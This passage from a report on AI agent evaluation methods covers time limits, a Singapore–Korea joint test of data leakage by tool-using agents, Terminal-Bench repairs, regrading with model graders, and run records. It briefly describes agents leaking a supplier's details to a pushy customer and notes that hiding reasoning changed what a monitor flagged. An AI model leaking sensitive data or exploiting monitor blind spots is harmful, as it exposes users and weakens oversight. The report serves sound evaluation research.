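Time limits can have a much larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench. With GPT-5.4 and the standard time limits, Codex scored about 20 points higher. When both had up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Because the limits are in real time, slow responses from the model provider could also lower a score. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with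 the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect.

Tight limits can make an agent look safer in a test. If the server stops a run before the agent reaches the step where it would have leaked data, a simple count of violations will include none from that run. A team should report stopped runs separately instead of counting them as safe.

### The same scenarios in two environments

In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested how much a safety result depends on who builds the test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 ordinary office and customer service tasks in which an agent handles sensitive data and nobody attacks the agent. In one, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends round a summary of the previous meeting, but the notes also mention a possible lawsuit against that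 company.

Each institute designed six scenarios and built all 12 in its own software. They used the same three agent models, judge model and written criteria, with ten runs per scenario and model. The environments differed in how the simulated user joined the conversation, whether some tools were live or imitations, and when a run was cut off.

| Scenarios from | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's environment | Fully safe, Korea's | Fully correct, Singapore's environment | Fully correct, Korea's |
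|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 52% | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 55% | 48% | 50% | 43% |
| Korea | A | 46% | 40% | 71% | 70% |
| Korea | B | 60% | 53% | 75% | 67% |
| Korea | C | 37% | 38% | 65% | 50% |

The main safety findings agreed. Model B was the safest in both environments, and no model was both fully safe and fully correct throughout. The institutes also found the same weakness when a pushy customer asked for a supplier's details. Models A and C usually gave a correct delivery update but were rarely or never fully safe, while Model B met every safety criterion.

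The rates of fully safe runs differ by at most 8 percentage points between the environments. With 50 to 60 runs in each environment, chance alone could explain that difference, but the comparison could also have missed a real difference of 10 points.

Correctness scores agreed less well between the two environments. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B had the highest share of fully correct runs in one environment (58%) and the lowest in the other (35%). That difference is 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

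Some of the other differences come from how the institutes counted runs. In Singapore's environment, 17 of the 180 runs of the Korean scenarios reached the step limit, and the percentages exclude them. No run in Korea's environment was excluded for this reason. If the 17 count as failures, Model C's fully correct rate in Singapore's environment falls from 65% to 57%, and the rates in the two environments are within 7 points of each other for all three models.

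The institutes also recorded how often a safety criterion did not apply because the agent never reached the relevant step. For Model C on the Korean scenarios, this happened for 2.5% of criteria in Singapore's environment and 19.1% in Korea's. Without that figure, a reader could mistake an agent that fails early for a careful one.

The results suggest that a team that rebuilds its test environment can expect a finding such as "leaks supplier details under pressure" to carry over, but it shouldn't compare the old and new percentages without an overlap run.

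### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through extensive checks before its release, and within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited it with the help of AI agents, and maintainers reviewed every repair. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the automatic checker disagreed. One checker required a database file to stay exactly as it was, which the instructions didn't mention.
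- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In eight tasks, the memory, disk space or time was too tight, or the environment was otherwise unreliable.

Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired version as 2.1 in May. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, an unusually large overlap run. The ranking stayed much the same, with no agent moving more than three places. Scores changed more. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points, while the two weakest agents lost a little.

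On average, the new score was 1.04 times the old one plus 2.1 points, so an agent that scored 50 on version 2.0 would be expected to score about 54 on version 2.1. But Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above what this formula predicts, probably because the repairs mostly affected hard tasks, which weak agents fail anyway. Linking two tests through a third agent can introduce a similar error, especially if that agent is much weaker than the ones the team wants to compare.

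The changed packages and websites are the greatest danger for a nightly test, because they can lower the agent's score when nobody has changed the agent or the test. Every such fault in Terminal-Bench made the benchmark's own reference solution fail. A team can therefore run the reference solution every night, without calling a model, and investigate the test first if the solution fails. A safety test can use a script that always commits the violation as a similar control, since the grader should always catch it.

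### Regrading old runs

If only the grader has changed, the team can apply the new grader to the old transcripts instead of running the old agent again. This works even after the provider has withdrawn the old model. Suppose the old grader found violations in 4% of September's runs, and a new, stricter grader finds them in 7% of October's. The team regrades September's transcripts, and the new grader finds violations in 9%. By the same standard, then, the agent's violation rate fell from 9% to 7%.

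Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* uses each task's version number to show whether earlier results can still be used after the task changes. If the first number changes, the agent's environment has changed, so the agents have to run the task again. If the second changes, only the checker has changed, and the saved files from earlier runs can be graded again. If the third changes, the old results still count. This saves money because revising one task doesn't require rerunning all the others.

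The third category has a weakness because it includes pinning a package whose version used to change. If an update to the package had already broken the task, some of the old results came from a broken test. The team should check when that update happened before reusing the old results.

Regrading is possible only if the team saved what the new grader needs. A grader that checks the final database for forbidden payments can't work from a transcript that contains only messages. The team also has to give the grader the same parts of every transcript, because hiding the model's reasoning greatly changed what Anthropic's monitor flagged.

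A model used as a grader can also change without notice. To detect this, a team can keep a set of transcripts labelled by people and have the model grade them again on every test date. The set should include transcripts from each environment, because a grader may be less reliable in one than in another. In the joint test by Singapore and Korea, people disagreed with the grader on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 18 of 408 in Korea's, although the grader and the criteria were the same. Most of the disagreements were about interpretation. In one run, the agent read only the titles of some issues, so it never saw the sensitive text inside them. The grader marked this as safe, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable.

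### When agents outgrow the test

As agents improve, they start to pass some tasks every time, and those tasks can no longer show which agent is better. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the best agent had reached 87.4% on that version by September 2026. The best agents scored about 34% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 when it was released. Because 3.0 is harder, the difference between these scores doesn't show whether agents got better or worse.

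Removing easy tasks has the same effect on a smaller scale. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, including 20 that every agent passes, removing those 20 lowers its score from 60% to 50%. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed two tasks that all the latest models had solved five times out of five, and six with other problems. It also gave every task an eight-hour limit so that the leading models would rarely run out of time. These changes raise the first number in the version, so agents have to run the benchmark again.

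METR's test has reached a similar limit. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that the model's estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 if it had done better and passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

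METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Comparing its results with earlier ones will again require models tested on both versions.

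Safety tests that agents always pass are worth keeping, but in a separate set with its own score, so they don't dilute the main set's average.

### What each run needs to record

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how the earlier run was done. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a saved run contains enough information to check a claim about the agent. A program checks for 12 kinds of evidence, such as the exact model version, the agent's permissions, the tool calls and the identity of the grader. Each counts as 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the score is the average.

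Solozobov applied this to four saved runs. Two public transcripts of real agents each scored 0.458, a real log from Inspect scored 0.667, and an invented example with very full records scored 0.833. Although their scores matched, one public transcript did not identify any grader and the other had an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. None of the three real runs fully identified the model version, and none of the four had everything needed to replay a decision under changed conditions.

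Four runs are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the public transcripts were never meant as evidence for a safety claim. Solozobov chose the 12 kinds of evidence without testing whether other reviewers would choose the same ones. The program also checks only whether the evidence is there, not whether it is correct. The list is still a useful starting point, and the cases in this section suggest some additions:

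| Source of difference | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, instructions, reasoning effort and sampling settings, permissions, and a copy or hash of the memory and skills |
| Harness | Name, version, tools, step and token limits, and rules for retries |
| Computing environment | Reserved and maximum memory, processors, time limit, software image, network access, model host and starting time |
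| Tasks | Version of each task, versions of outside packages, and the result of the reference solution on the same day |
| Grader | Version, full instructions, what it could see, its verdict on each criterion (including "not applicable"), and any corrections by people |
| Analysis | Version of the code, and every excluded run with the reason |
| Results | Full transcript, final files and database state, and errors |

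Software can collect nearly all of this automatically, and a CI job can reject a result if a required field is empty. The exact model version is the hardest to get, because some providers don't disclose it. In that case, the team can store with each run the model's answers to a short, fixed set of prompts, as evidence of whether the model has changed.
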